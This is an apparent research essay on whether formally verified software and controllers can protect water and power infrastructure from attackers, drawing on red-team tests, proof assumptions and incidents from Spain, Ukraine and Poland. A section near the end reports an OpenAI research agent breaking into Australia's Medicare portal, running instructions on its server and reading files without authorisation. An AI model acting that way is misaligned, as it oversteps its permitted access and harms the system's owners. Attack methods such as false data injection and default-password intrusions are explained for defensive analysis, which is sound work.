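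Buterin's version of this idea is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a term he introduced in 2023. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to spread them widely so that protection does not depend on one dominant power. His 2025 reply to *AI 2027* applies the idea to an extreme scenario, with defences including sensors and air filters in ordinary buildings. A verified firewall that any utility could install would fit d/acc well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. If so, societies may have time for slow work such as redesigning plants.

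The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls ChatGPT's developer, is funding the broad approach. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba compares it to how societies made fire and electricity safer, with hydrants, building codes, circuit breakers and independent testing. He admits that resilience to fire took millennia and to electricity decades, while resilience to AI must be built within years.

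Deliberate attacks also differ from fires and car crashes because attackers look for the least protected target, which weakens the comparison with road safety. Measures that greatly reduce accidental harm may therefore do less against attacks. Remedies avoid some of this problem because they work whatever the route of attack. A reserve of clean water helps a town whether its waterworks failed because of a storm, a faulty patch or an intruder, so nobody has to predict the cause.

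In cybersecurity, the foundation wants to help organisations that can't afford to adopt AI defences quickly. A small water company with one computer technician can't keep up with hundreds of patches a year. A publicly funded verified component could be especially useful to such a company because it costs little to copy and should need fewer repairs. The company would still need help installing it and checking its assumptions.

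Countries also have a competitive reason to prepare. Jackson argues that resilience can be an advantage in the AI race because a country's long-term position depends on the benefit it gets from AI minus its losses from accidents and attacks. A country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could overtake an early leader.

Individual companies have weaker incentives. Goldstein observes that spending on stability often shows no measurable return, because nobody records the outages it prevents. A water company also pays the full cost of a relief valve or a verified controller, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and to the hospitals and factories that depend on it. Without regulation or public money, many companies will probably spend too little on both.

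## Whether a proof holds against an intelligent attacker

A water company that pays for a verified controller needs it to keep working when someone attacks it. Supporters of verified infrastructure disagree about how much of society it could protect, but all their arguments depend on proofs holding up against people who search for gaps. One of the most thorough tests of this involved aircraft.

### Attacks on verified aircraft

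DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which Dalrymple cites as a precedent for his firewall, set out to remove the software flaws that let hackers take over vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), two of whom worked at DARPA, describe the programme in *The HACMS program*. The attackers were a Red Team of professional penetration testers who had all the documentation and source code. Physical attacks were out of scope, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can aim them at many vehicles at once, as is also possible with power stations and waterworks.

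Before the researchers changed anything, the Red Team spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It took over a small quadcopter in flight by cutting off the legitimate operator. The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that prevent memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. After 16 months they had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and had proved three properties of the system:

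- It has no memory errors.
- It drops any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- It eventually acts on any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches it.

The Red Team had another six weeks and could not break in. These properties don't show that the quadcopter flies well or will never crash. They are useful because they close the routes that hackers use most. Memory errors account for 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

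The second round was closer to the situation of a utility, which can rarely replace all its software. The researchers added an unverified camera program, running on Linux, to the computer that handled communications and flight plans, and used seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, to isolate it from the verified code. They made similar changes to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. This time the Red Team started with administrator rights inside the Linux part, but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. During one flight the Red Team destroyed the camera program, and the quadcopter flew on normally. A waterworks could use the same design to run an old reporting program beside a verified pump controller without letting an intruder in the old program reach the controller.

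In the last phase, the researchers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take the helicopter out of a permitted area. Malware could not make the helicopter leave this area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker loaded it or it arrived in a camera. This is encouraging evidence about attacks by insiders and suppliers, but only attacks on software outside the verified core. An insider with the authority to replace the kernel or redraw the permitted area could still defeat the geofence.

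The proofs did not rule out every attack. Jamming can stop messages from arriving. A thief who steals the operator's key can send authenticated, well-formed commands, and the third property guarantees that the aircraft will act on them. The geofence would limit the damage if the aircraft's position data were correct. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a proof. Six weeks was a serious effort for human experts, but AI agents can now search for much longer at little cost.

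### What the kernel's proof assumes

In the second round, the defenders relied on the seL4 kernel for separation. In its verified configurations, seL4 behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some processors the proof also covers the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that a program running on the kernel cannot read or change other programs' data, or take their resources, without permission. Not every property has been proved for every processor.

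seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. It assumes that the hardware matches its description and that nobody has tampered with it. It also assumes that other devices don't write directly to memory and overwrite the kernel. Many network cards can write to memory, so engineers have to verify their drivers too or contain the cards in some other way.

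The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing, so an attacker might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on timing and on a version for multicore processors as still under way. According to the project's own explanation, formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

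The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in its 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and in the proof's assumptions about hardware and compilers. These are the developers' own figures, but outside researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere.

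### Bugs around verified code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that other researchers had verified. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so the service can survive the loss of one. The rules that keep the computers in agreement, called protocols, are hard to program correctly.

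Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fed the systems unusual network and disk behaviour, and checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none. Mature systems without proofs had many. Outside the protocols, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could slip extra commands into a request |
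| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A promised guarantee did not hold |

The connecting code typically ran to only a few hundred lines. In one case it assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when half of one arrived first. The proof was sound but relied on a false description of the network.

The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample. The study also focused on source code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, the findings suggest that testing the thin layer around the proof as thoroughly as possible would be a fairly inexpensive remedy. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

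Tests of compilers have produced similar evidence. In 2011, John Regehr's team reported 325 bugs found by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but Fisher and colleagues explain that these came from an unverified part and from a mistaken hardware model. Testing that used about six years of computer time found no errors of the kind the proof excluded. Both attackers and testers can read a proof's published assumptions and start there.

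### Code that AI has verified

AI now writes some proofs and also attacks the programs they cover, and it has done both with the Lean compression library that Ammann cited as a sign of progress. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent attacked the library with standard bug-hunting tools. The theorems were removed first, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. Overnight, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

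It did find two bugs outside the verified code. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The other was in the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A small malicious file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The library's main theorem, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, applies only to files smaller than 1 gigabyte. A more important limit for security is that it covers only compressed files the library made itself. An attacker can send a file that no correct compressor would produce, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens when the library decompresses it. A specification for a hostile setting needs to cover every possible input, as ARIA's outline for a verified login server does.

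An attacker could also target the program that checks proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a very short false proof of the theorem appear valid. Lean's logical definition of an operation on text disagreed with the compiled version, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The false proof passed only because it relied on Lean's compiler as well as the small kernel that normally checks proofs. Users can have Lean list this extra assumption, so a utility that accepts certificates from outside could refuse any that depend on the compiler. It could also run a second, independently written checker. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory problem within about three hours and corrected the rest within five days.

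Mistakes in the specification or proof are more troubling, because a user has no obvious warning of them. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. Four were in the specifications and proofs, among them a wrong constant and a false proof. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that not all of libcrux is verified and says that the code's documentation records which parts are. That helps a careful user avoid the problems in unverified code, but not those in the specifications and proofs.

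When AI writes the code, "verified" may mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier research method on simple programming tasks. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be; the verifier had checked other things, such as whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a definition in the specification, though this measure excludes some programs with useful conditions written directly into the code.

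Vempaty and colleagues built their own system that requires the link to the specification, but 11 to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Their example is a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result of zero or more, a program that always returns zero will pass verification. The water tank's always-on pump met its specification in the same way.

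In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote specifications for repairs to real software, and only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones usually constrained only part of the required behaviour. People make such mistakes too. A Strange Attractor mentions a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon. But if AI makes proofs much easier to produce and specifications only slightly better, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that no checker can detect.

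### When the mathematics underneath weakens

Proofs about who may send commands usually depend on cryptography. The quadcopter drops messages from unauthenticated senders, but this protects it only if an outsider cannot imitate an authenticated one. For equipment that accepts signed commands, the guarantee has this form:

$$\Pr[\text{accepts an outsider's command}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{outsider forges a signature}]$$

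If forgery becomes easy, the right-hand side approaches 1. The inequality is still true, and it no longer protects anything.

RSA, a widely used signature system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Each user publishes a number $N$, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can sign as that user. The best known general method for large numbers takes a time roughly proportional to

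$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}\,(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number is about a billion times as hard to factor as a 1,024-bit one.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit challenge number, the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The same month, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a forgery technique that requires no factoring and is practical against 1,024-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made both forging signatures and factoring cheaper for 1,024-bit keys, though keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents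 Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

Keys of 1,024 bits were already obsolete, so these results don't endanger a utility that has kept up with current advice. They matter more for equipment that stays in service for decades. A controller verified years ago with a short key would still have a valid certificate today, and its owner couldn't learn from the proof that the key had become weak.

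This kind of assumption is unusually exposed to AI. Whether anyone can forge a signature depends on what attackers can work out, unlike a storm's maximum inflow, and the formula above describes only the best method known so far. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims at the end of November that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence of a break as of 5 December. US agencies had said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat.

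Newer signature systems can weaken too. HAWK is a candidate for a standard meant to resist quantum computers, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos model found a previously unexploited symmetry in the underlying mathematics. Attacking HAWK still takes exponential time, but its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. Engineers can require two signatures based on different mathematical problems, so that the chance of a forged command is no higher than the chance of forging the harder signature. They can also make the signature system easy to replace and record its security in the certificate as an assumption with a review date.

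### False readings that agree with each other

A controller can run perfect software, accept only genuine commands and still flood a town if it acts on false readings. In the earlier example, an attacker defeated the tank's monitor by making the level sensor show 60 cubic metres. A consistency check can often catch this. If the inflow meter shows 6 cubic metres a minute and the pump is off, the level should rise by 6 cubic metres each minute. If it stays at 60, the check sets off an alarm.

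Now suppose the attacker controls all the meters. The tank's level is 60 and rising by 6 a minute with the pump off, but the readings show no inflow, no pumping and a steady level of 60. The check can only catch readings that no real tank could produce. These pass because they agree with each other and with the world model, as they would for a real tank with its inflow shut off. The monitor therefore does not turn the pump on, and the tank overflows in the seventh minute.

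Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, an extended version of a 2009 paper, found the same weakness in how control centres monitor power grids. A control centre collects a list of meter readings $z$ and calculates the state of the grid $\hat{x}$ that fits them best. In a simplified model, a matrix $H$ gives the readings that each state should produce. The software suspects bad data if the mismatch exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

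$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau$$

Comparing meter readings with the estimated state of the grid works well for finding a broken meter, because its readings usually disagree with those of its neighbours. But if an attacker changes readings by the same amounts that a shift to a different grid state would, the estimate moves to that state and the mismatch between readings and estimate stays the same. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, changing ten readings was enough in most cases to falsify the estimate of one chosen quantity.

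The attack is much harder in practice than that number suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker must know how the grid is currently connected, which changes often and is usually known only at the control centre. The attacker must also alter meters in protected places or intercept their readings. The simplified model becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something wrong. A fully automatic controller would remove the safeguard those operators provide, even if its software was verified.

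Independent measurements help because the attacker has to falsify them as well. A float switch wired straight to the tank's pump works regardless of what happens on the network. With three separate level gauges, the controller can use the middle reading. If an attacker controls one gauge, the middle reading still falls within the range of the other two. The gauges need different wiring and preferably different makers, since a flaw in one model could otherwise affect all three.

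For a grid, the useful measure is how much of its state can be determined from the protected meters alone. If they determine the whole state in the simplified model, no false readings from other meters can be consistent with them and indicate a different state. Small measurement errors let an attacker distort the estimated state somewhat, but the engineer can calculate by how much. The proof then needs to assume that nobody has altered the protected meters, which guards and inspectors can help ensure, rather than that no reading anywhere has been falsified.

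### Neural controllers and a limited attacker

Engineers can put this kind of attacker into the world model and prove that a neural controller copes. Take the original tank, whose pump responds at once, and suppose an attacker can shift the level reading $y$ by up to 2 cubic metres from the true level $x$. A very small neural network might choose the pump rate like this:

$$u = \min\bigl(8,\; \max(0,\; y - 92)\bigr)$$

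The expression $\max(0, \cdot)$ is a standard building block of neural networks, and 8 is the pump's limit. The pump has to remove at least $x - 94$ to prevent an overflow. Since $y$ is at least $x - 2$, the network's $y - 92$ is at least $x - 94$. At any safe level the required rate is at most 6, which is within the pump's limit. The controller is therefore safe against every false reading within the attacker's range.

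The drawback is that with accurate readings the pump now starts at 92 instead of 94. The proof also fails if the attacker can shift the reading by 3. At a true level of 100, the gauge would show 97, the network would set a rate of 5, and the tank could reach 101. To judge a claim that a neural controller for a power or water system is verified, a reader therefore needs to know how large the system is, which property the proof covers, and what an attacker can do in the model. A proof that a grid returns to its normal state after a small disturbance may be valuable to its operators without covering falsified meter readings.

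Larger networks make the calculation much harder, for the reasons raised in the dispute over interval arithmetic. The black-box design that Mehmood and colleagues tried on simulated aircraft avoids the calculation, because its proof holds whatever the network commands. But the decision module checks each plan using the positions it receives, so false positions could lead it to approve a plan that causes a collision.

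### Which routes a proof can close

Some attacks use legitimate access, so a proof is useful to the extent that it limits what that access allows. With ARIA's proposed access program, a stolen laptop could open one pumping station and no others. Suppliers are harder to limit because they may provide the parts that the proof relies on. They might also misrepresent the proof. Kobeissi (2026) shows in *Verification Facade* how insecure cryptographic code can pass as verified when the verification covers less than it appears to. Buyers should therefore rerun the checks and read the specification rather than rely on a "verified" label.

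Engineers can prove that a system tolerates certain losses, although a proof cannot prevent an explosion. If the tank had two pumps, each able to remove 8 cubic metres a minute, either could handle the maximum inflow alone, so a proof could cover the destruction of one pump but not both.

| Attack route | What a proof can exclude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Whole classes of flaw in the verified code, such as memory errors | The specification covers hostile inputs, and the checker, hardware and surrounding code work as described |
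| False data | Unsafe commands when readings are wrong by a limited amount, or when only a few sensors are false | The attacker cannot exceed the stated limit |
| Stolen or forged credentials | Actions beyond what the stolen identity may do, but not misuse of its normal permissions | The permissions are narrow, and nobody can forge a more powerful identity |
| Insider | Harm from someone confined to the unverified parts | The insider cannot change the verified code, the specification or the permissions |
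| Supplier | Harm from a compromised component that the verified core keeps isolated | The core and its hardware are genuine, and the component cannot write directly to the core's memory |
| Physical damage | Unsafe operation after losses that the model includes, but not the damage itself | The attacker destroys no more than the model allows |

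## What verified control would have changed in real failures

How much a proof helps a utility depends on how infrastructure fails. Investigators have shown how several recent blackouts and break-ins began, what they damaged and whether a controller made an unsafe decision. That is enough to judge whether a verified controller, verified software or a gatekeeper that blocks unproved actions would have helped.

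### A blackout without an attacker

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is probably the best case for verified control. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and the cause was not an attack. That June, Dalrymple (2025) cited the blackout in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* as an example of what AI could help mitigate, if the AI came with mathematical guarantees. He expected AI to manage batteries better and to stop renewable sources from disturbing the grid's frequency.

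He was writing before the investigation ended, and it found a different problem. In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators concluded that the voltage had risen too high, which had never before caused a blackout on the European grid.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A surplus pushes the voltage up, so something has to absorb it, especially when the lines are lightly loaded. Many of Spain's wind and solar farms absorbed it only in fixed proportion to their output:

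$$Q = P\tan\varphi$$

Here $P$ is the useful power a farm produces, $Q$ is the reactive power it absorbs, and $\cos\varphi$ is its power factor. With a power factor of 0.98, $\tan\varphi$ is about 0.2. A farm producing 100 megawatts then absorbs about 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power), however high the voltage climbs. If the farm cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only about 10 megavars, and the voltage rises further.

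Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty. The grid had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low during a series of oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

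At 12:32:57 about 355 megawatts of generation near Granada disconnected. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and a second after that another 928 megawatts disconnected in five provinces. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for those that remained. Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first loss. Automatic systems had begun to disconnect customers, which helps with a shortage of generation but does not absorb reactive power. By reducing the load on the lines, it may have pushed the voltage higher.

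Protective equipment disconnected each generator to save it from damage. As with the two power lines that supplied one city, decisions that made sense for each piece of equipment brought down the whole system. Many of the protective devices also had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

An automatic controller could have connected the reactors in time. The voltage had been swinging since 10:30, which would have given the controller two hours of warning. But it would not have needed AI or a proof. ENTSO-E says the remedies it recommends, including generators that respond to voltage and better protection settings, are already technically feasible.

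A proof would be more useful where operators must pursue two aims at once. The Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations, but the steps they took also raised the voltage. A verified controller could handle both, with a proof that no step it takes to calm an oscillation pushes the voltage past its limit.

Such a proof would need accurate information about the generators, as an example with partly invented figures shows. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines. Suppose generators disconnect at 440, and losing the largest one raises the voltage by 3. The grid survives that loss if

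$$V + 3 < 440$$

This holds at 435. But if some generators are actually set to disconnect at 437, the voltage reaches 438, they disconnect too, and the cascade begins. The proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a false assumption about the settings.

According to Digital Substation, grid operators' calculations that morning showed the grid to be "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any single component. A proof based on the same model would have given the same assurance. A runtime monitor might have detected that the model was wrong, but only with the right measurements. pv magazine reports that the operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators supplied.

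A verified controller could therefore have prevented this blackout if the grid had also had automatic reactors, better measurements and correct protection settings. Those improvements alone might have prevented the blackout.

### Genuine commands from the wrong people

Attackers caused the blackout in western Ukraine in December 2015, which affected 250,000 people according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. They entered the office networks of electricity distribution companies through phishing emails, stole logins for remote access, and opened circuit breakers from the operators' screens. They also overwrote the software in devices that connected the control rooms to substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and restored power by hand within hours.

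The breakers opened in response to valid commands, and no controller miscalculated. Perfectly verified software would also have opened them if its specification was to carry out any command from an authorised account.

A gatekeeper that judged the effect of each command could have limited the damage. Let $O$ be the set of substations that the control room has disconnected in the past hour, and $L_i$ the load at substation $i$. The gatekeeper allows another disconnection only if the total stays within a limit:

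$$\sum_{i \in O} L_i \le 10 \text{ megawatts}$$

If an intruder tries to disconnect 30 substations with a load of 4 megawatts each, the gatekeeper allows only two disconnections, so customers lose 8 megawatts instead of 120.

Operators sometimes have to cut far more than 10 megawatts to save the grid from a shortage, so the rule needs an exception. Because a shortage lowers the frequency everywhere on a connected grid, the gatekeeper could lift the limit when a meter at its own substation shows a low frequency, a reading that an intruder in the control room cannot fake. The gatekeeper would have to run at the substations, on equipment whose software nobody can overwrite from the control room. Otherwise the Ukrainian attackers would have overwritten it as well.

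### Default passwords in Poland

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck energy sites across Poland during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber-incident teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The team concluded that one group was responsible for all of them and that its aim was purely destructive.

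Each farm's firewall also provided remote access for maintenance. Its login page was reachable from the internet and didn't require two-factor authentication. Companies in the industry often use the same password at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many farms. Once inside, they found controllers, communication devices and computers that still had their default passwords.

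They used one of these default accounts to load corrupted software onto the devices that link the farms to the grid operator. The devices then restarted endlessly. The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms went on generating electricity. Even if all 30 had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

Verified software might have blocked this step. The newer devices could check a digital signature before accepting new software, but this feature was off by default and nobody had switched it on. It also had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it. A proof could have ruled out the flaw, but it wouldn't have helped while the feature was off. On devices from another manufacturer, the attackers logged in as administrator with a default password and ran a command to delete every file, which a verified operating system would also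 have carried out.

A few of the farms' computers ran the same control software as the others but had a different administrator password. The attackers tried to guess it, failed, and did no damage to those machines. This is unusually direct evidence that changing the password would have been enough to protect the others, at least against these attackers and on this equipment.

At the large heat plant, intruders had spent months exploring the network and had stolen accounts that let them move through it freely. They used these accounts to distribute a program that destroys data, but ordinary security software on the plant's computers recognised the activity and blocked it. Although nobody had verified that software, it prevented more destruction than any other digital defence in the campaign.

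### From a wind farm to a heat plant

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. Its staff first blamed the shutdown on contractors doing maintenance. CERT Polska suspected an attack and spent more than three months reconstructing it for its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

The attackers started from one of the wind farms, where a mobile router had a SIM card for the private network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. They scanned this network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's internal network. After a week of reconnaissance, they switched several controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

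A proof about the controllers' decisions would not have helped, because the attackers had stopped them from making any. The designers could have required someone to turn a switch on the device before it would stop, a simple mechanical limit of the kind Idaho National Laboratory recommends.

The private network is a better argument for verification. It should have let each site talk to the grid operator, but its configuration let any site connect to any other. ARIA's verified access program, which keeps the configured connections $R$ within the permitted ones $A$, addresses the same weakness. For a network of 500 devices, $A$ needs 500 connections, one from each device to the operator. If any two devices can also reach each other, $R$ contains a further

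$$\frac{500 \times 499}{2} = 124{,}750$$

connections that nobody asked for. Under the verified program, the attackers could have taken over the wind farm's router and still had no route to the heat plant.

Networks of this type already have a setting that keeps devices apart, and CERT Polska recommends turning it on. The proof would add assurance that the devices stay separated after every later configuration change. This could be useful because a survey found that the open configuration was common in Poland, and the team believes it is common elsewhere.

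The grid operators had tried to guard against intruders by requiring communication between their systems and the farms to pass through a simple serial connection, which makes it harder to attack the operator from a farm. But they set no requirements for the router's administration page, which the attackers used to get in. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in a similar place, the thin layer of ordinary code around a verified system.

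Engineers at the heat plant began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the control programs. No customer lost heat. The backups and the staff's quick response limited the harm, and neither depended on how the attackers had entered.

### Water controllers on the internet

The best-known recent attacks on American water systems were simpler. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into Israeli-made Unitronics controllers at several utilities. The controllers were accessible from the internet and had a default password or none. One ran a station that maintained water pressure for customers of the utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An anti-Israel message appeared on its screen, staff switched to manual operation, and the water kept flowing. A small water scheme in the west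 of Ireland lost its supply for two days after a similar attack.

The intruders could replace the program on these controllers, and a proof about the original program would then have given no protection. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware, which runs only code that comes with a valid proof, would have limited what the intruders could install, provided that an administrator's password was not enough to change the rules the code must satisfy. Changing the default password and taking the controller off the internet would have cost almost nothing.

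As far as is publicly known, nobody in these incidents tried to overflow a tank or burst a pipe, so they are no test of the kind of protection that the water tank's monitor provides. If an intruder had tried, a separate monitor with its own hardware might have prevented the damage even after the intruder took over the main controller.

### Trains that stopped and an airport that closed

In August 2023, someone in north-western Poland stopped about 20 trains by broadcasting the radio signal for an emergency stop. Nobody was hurt. The signal is a short sequence of tones that anyone with a suitable transmitter can send.

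Stopping the trains was the safe response, and a verified controller would also have stopped them, because a train that ignores an emergency signal may hit another. The chance that an outsider could produce a valid signal, a term in the previous section's formula for forged commands, was 1. The remedy is a radio system that checks who is sending, and verified code could make that check more reliable.

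Even that involves a trade-off, because the check may reject a genuine emergency signal. Suppose that missing a genuine signal does 10,000 times as much harm as a false stop, and that the check wrongly rejects one genuine signal in 1,000. The check is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten false stops for every genuine signal. Engineers need to weigh these harms to write a good specification, even though they can verify the code without doing so.

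In September 2025, ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, disabled check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplied to European airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and airlines delayed or cancelled flights. The software did not control physical equipment. Verified software could have kept the attackers out if they had exploited a programming flaw, but probably not if they had used a stolen login. The disruption was widespread because the airports depended on the same supplier, and a practised manual procedure would have reduced it whatever the cause.

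Dalrymple's other example was a fire at an electrical substation that had already closed Heathrow for a day that March and, he noted, led to more than 1,300 cancelled flights. He suggested that a specialised AI could watch for the usual warning signs of a failing transformer, such as deteriorating oil, worn insulation and overheating. Britain's electricity system operator later found that an oil sample had revealed raised moisture in 2018, seven years before the fire, and that the grid company had not acted on it properly. Better detection would therefore have helped only if someone had responded to the warning.

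Verified control might have helped more with the recovery. Heathrow had power available from other substations but needed hours to reconfigure its internal network. Switching a large site from one supply to another is a bounded problem because the equipment has known limits, but a mistake could overload a cable. A controller proven to keep every step within those limits could have let the airport switch faster.

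### An intruder that was an AI

The intruders in all these attacks were people, but on 19 June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

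OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the portal as a store of non-sensitive information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to government websites during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed that month.

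No equipment was at risk, and no controller made a decision. But the weakness lay in the software itself, so verified software fits this case better than any of the others. For a portal that publishes statistics, the specification could be short:

$$\text{for every request } r:\quad \text{effect}(r) \in \{\text{return a published table},\ \text{reject}\}$$

A server that provably satisfied this for every possible request would not have run the agent's instructions. The proof would also have had to cover the supporting software, because a flaw there could have let the same instructions through.

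OpenAI could also have put a gatekeeper between the agent and the internet, but it is much harder to specify what the gatekeeper should have checked. A list of approved websites would not have been enough, because the agent attacked through a public page that a researcher might reasonably visit. The gatekeeper would have had to tell an ordinary request from one that exploited a flaw nobody knew about. It could have allowed only downloads from a fixed list of files, but that would have made the agent far less useful for research. This supports the critics' view that general AI is hard to bound, even though the server the agent attacked would have been fairly easy to protect.

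Nearly 12 weeks also passed between the break-in and the warning to the Australian agency. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. The agency's security staff saw the email about 36 hours later. Runtime monitoring of the agent could have led to an earlier warning, even without a complete specification of permitted behaviour.

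### Causes and remedies

| Failure | How it began | Main damage | Did a controller make an unsafe decision? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Phishing and stolen logins | Blackout lasting hours | No, breakers obeyed valid commands | Gatekeeper that limits disconnections |
| Iberian grid, April 2025 | Rising voltage and too little automatic control | Blackout in two countries | Yes, taken together, though each generator protected itself | Verified or conventional automatic voltage control, with correct settings |
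| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Remote login without a second check, default passwords | Loss of remote control | No | New passwords, signature checks switched on |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Open private network, default password | Short shutdown | No, attackers stopped the controllers | Separation of devices, perhaps with verified access software |
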